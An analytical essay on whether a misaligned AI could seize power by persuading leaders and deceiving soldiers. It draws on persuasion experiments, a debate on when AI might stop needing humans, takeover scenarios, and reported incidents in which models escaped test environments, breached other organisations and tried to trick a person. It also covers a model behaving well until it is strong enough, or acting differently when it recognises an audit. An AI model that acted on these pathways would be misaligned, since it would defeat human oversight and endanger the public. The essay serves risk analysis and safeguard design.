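An AI that relied on a lawful leader would have to persuade him, and AI models have become very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against skilled humans in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again.

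The AI models moved people about 12.9 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional fundraisers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. After the debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, their score rose to 9.7, but that improvement could be due to chance.

The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

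Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Talking to an AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In another of the experiments, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied 14,779 British adults. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the next. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The approaches that changed the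 most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

A misaligned adviser would also hide its goal. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a Google model a covert goal and tested it on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They compared its conversations with arguments printed on cards. On public policy and finance, the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. On health, a model with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening a belief people already leaned towards. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

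### Persuading a commander

The 12.9-point rise was in average agreement with a policy, so it can't be read as the share of generals who could be talked into a coup. The participants were paid volunteers with little to lose, discussing questions on which reasonable people differ. A commander has a career at stake, and he has lawyers and a staff to advise him. He also knows his subject, which seems to help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

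In some ways, though, a real adviser's position is stronger. It can talk to a leader every day, so it matters less that the effect of each conversation fades, though Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. It can also control much of what the leader reads, whereas the volunteers had opinions and information from elsewhere. And it only has to convince him of a false claim that he would act on for good reasons of his own, without persuading him to support a coup.

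If AI is better at getting people to act on views they already hold, as the petition result suggests, a president who already thinks the opposition is plotting against him would be at more risk than one who has never thought of suspending parliament. He might need only a few convincing details to suspend it.

Knowing a leader well might give an adviser less of an advantage than people fear. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier set of experiments with 19 models and 76,977 people. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them less than one point more persuasive. Training and instructions made much more difference, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But these models had only a few facts about each person, whereas a president's adviser might have years of his messages.

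The studies show that AI can out-argue experts in writing and that people often accept its false claims. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether AI could get an experienced commander to deploy troops.

### The AI would still depend on people

Even if the AI succeeded, it would still run on computers that people build, power and repair. This dependence is probably the strongest reply to the idea that it could do without human loyalty. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI, debate how long the dependence will last.

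Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a system that could keep its power stations running, mine its own materials, make its own chips and go on growing even if every human died. She thinks we'll more likely than not have it within ten years. Lee puts the chance of having it within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and that AI will supply the brains. Lee points out that a human hand can feel how hard it is gripping and can heal after a cut, while a robot that wears out in a week is hardly worth building. He also notes that much of the knowledge in a chip factory has never been written down. He thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades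 to restart production.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, so an AI that killed or badly frightened them would soon stop working. But she adds that the number could shrink to a few thousand, or a few hundred. An AI might then manage with a small group of people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

However, the AI's dependence on people protects them only if they use it, so the refusal argument applies here too. Workers at a power station can switch off the AI's electricity, but they have to know they should. Most people keep doing their jobs after a coup, even under a government they dislike, because they and their neighbours need the electricity too. If an AI ruled through a lawful president, the workers might not notice a coup.

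Workers would have more time than a sentry at a roadblock to discover that they were serving an AI. An AI that depended on millions of them would have to keep them cooperating for years, and any who learned the truth could stop.

### Rivals and missing steps

An AI that had captured one army would also face foreign armies, nuclear weapons and intelligence services, many of them using AI from other companies. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power doesn't help if the AIs are willing to cooperate against people. The 2023 post describes scenarios in which one AI secretly takes over the others, bribes them, or finds that they have all come to share its hostility to humans.

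Much depends on whether AIs from different developers would side with each other. Two misaligned systems with different goals would be competitors, and either might gain by exposing the other. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggests that superhuman AIs would be better at making binding promises to each other than to people. That is possible, but neither work gives evidence for it. A reader objected in a reply to the post that the story's ending would not happen if a trustworthy AI could stop a hostile one, or if people kept control of the dangerous machines.

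Stories of this kind also tend to give little detail about the difficult parts. In the 2023 post, the AI "persuades one of the labs" to let it build robots, and "perhaps" manufactures a big war. The post covers the war in a single sentence, though starting one on false pretences without any government finding out would be among the hardest secret operations ever attempted. Another reader classed the post as exploratory engineering, meaning a sketch of how something could work under certain assumptions rather than a forecast that it will.

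Each missing step lowers the odds. Eight independent steps with a 70 per cent chance each would give the whole plan about a 6 per cent chance of working. Believers in takeover reply that there are many possible plans. With five independent plans of this kind, the chance that at least one works is about 26 per cent. But the plans wouldn't be independent, since a failed first attempt would put people on guard against a second.

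An AI with poor odds of success might therefore do better to behave well and wait until robots improved those odds. It would have less reason to wait if it expected its developers to replace it with a newer model before then.

### Three uses of deceived soldiers

| What the soldiers are for | Access the AI would need | Coordination | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brief act that nobody can undo | One commander's trust, or one headquarters' messages | A few units | Hours |
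| Lasting control of a country | The national leader and most of what he reads | Army, police, ministries and courts | Years |
| A bridge until machines replace people | Leaders, weapons buyers and AI developers | Much of the economy | Perhaps ten years if Cotra is right, fifty if Lee is |

The easiest case to imagine is a brief act by deceived soldiers. They might kill someone, provoke a war, or keep engineers from shutting down a data centre. Soldiers have acted on false orders for short periods before. But afterwards the AI would still need electricity that humans supply, and people would be looking for whoever was responsible. A single act would be enough only if it achieved the AI's whole aim or gave it time to do something more important.

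Lasting control is much harder, because thousands of soldiers and officials would have to stay deceived for years. An AI could avoid this by persuading a leader to give real orders, but its control would then depend on him. He could lose an election, die, buy his advice from another company, or stop listening once he had the power he wanted.

A bridge would take longest, but it might require the least deception of soldiers, because none of them has to receive a strange order. Governments and companies want robots for their own reasons, and most of the people in the 2023 post's story know what they are building and are wrong only about what the AI will eventually do with it. The AI has to deceive its developers and buyers about its goals, and then behave well for years.

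Cotra and Lee also discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An army is probably the closest existing thing to such a workforce, since soldiers are used to following radio instructions without hearing the reasons. But Lee thinks a society run this way would need tens of millions of people, many more than any army has.

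### Could deception speed up military automation?

The purpose of the war in the 2023 post is to pressure each country to automate or lose. That part of the story is believable even if the rest isn't, because governments that feel threatened buy weapons faster and ask fewer questions about them. A false report of an enemy's robot programme might have the same effect without a war.

A failed deception could have the same effect. Suppose an army discovered that a forged order had fooled one of its battalions. Its generals might conclude that people are too easy to deceive, and hand more of the checking, and then more of the fighting, to machines. Or they might conclude that they had trusted machines too much, and go back to couriers and paper. Their response would probably depend on whether the public blamed the soldiers or the software.

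If automation did speed up, the deception would only have to last until people's refusal to cooperate no longer mattered, whether or not they had accepted the AI's rule by then. For example, a soldier who learns in the fifth year that he has been misled can still refuse to fight, but this does little good if robots took over his job in the fourth.

### What current systems have done

AI systems have already left the environments where people meant to keep them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered three organisations' systems without permission. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta has reported something similar, according to Axios' *OpenAI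 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The OpenAI agents also got into some of the company's own internal systems. The stored secrets they could read included credentials for a tool that monitors the company's security. This is somewhat relevant to Karnofsky's "fakery", since a system that wanted to show its owners a false picture would need access to such tools. But being able to read credentials doesn't show that a system could deceive a company for years.

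In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running harmful software for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Of these incidents, this is the closest to deceiving soldiers, because an AI tried to get a human to act for it under false pretences.

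The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's breaches, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

These incidents make the stories' early steps more believable. The idea that one company's AI might break into another AI company was speculation in 2023, and it has now happened. But Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills, so a model that went too far may have been overdoing its task rather than pursuing a separate aim of its own. As of early December 2026, no AI is publicly known to have directed troops for its own ends.

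### Safeguards in models and procurement

Forethought and other writers on AI and coups propose that armies use only models that follow the law, buy them from several suppliers, and have auditors check them for hidden loyalties. They were thinking mainly of human conspirators, and each safeguard works differently against a misaligned AI.

A model that reliably followed the law would be a serious obstacle to a general who wanted help with a coup. Requiring models to follow the law offers less protection against a misaligned system, which may not have learned to respect the law. A president whom an AI persuades to mobilise the army may break no law, and the AI may break none either. The president needs honest advice, and a rule against helping with coups doesn't guarantee that.

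Buying models from several suppliers can help or harm, depending on how an army uses them. Suppose each of three suppliers' models has an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty. If each model runs a third of the army by itself, there is about a 14 per cent chance that a disloyal model runs at least one part of the army. If all three must agree before an important recommendation goes forward, a false one gets through only when all three are disloyal and share the same aim. The chance that all three are disloyal is one in 8,000. Requiring agreement would, however, delay decisions and let a single model wrongly block a genuine warning.

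The figure of one in 8,000 holds only if the models are independent. If Karnofsky is right that AIs might coordinate, or if one has got into another's systems, using three suppliers could be no safer than using one. An army could reduce this danger by keeping the models on separate networks and not letting any of them see the others' outputs.

If a model's hidden loyalty showed itself in one situation out of 10,000, auditors would need about 30,000 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Software could run that many tests, but the model would also have to behave as it would in a real crisis, and a deceptive model that recognised a test would behave differently. Auditors have a better chance of finding the loyalty if they can examine how the model was trained as well as ask it questions.

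The persuasion experiments suggest an easier precaution. An army could limit its AI advisers to short messages at human speed whenever a commander was deciding whether to use force at home, and have a human officer argue the other side. The AI could still do harm, because even with this limit it was as persuasive as the coached debaters in the experiments. Short messages would also leave out evidence that the commander might want to check, so he would need the full record and somebody other than the AI to read it for him.

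Cotra would like someone to work out how many people today's AI systems depend on and to track the number each year. Governments could use the count as a warning. While the number is in the tens of millions, an AI that lost people's cooperation would be in trouble, however well it had deceived an army. If the number fell to the thousands, those people would need protection, and so would their freedom to stop work.
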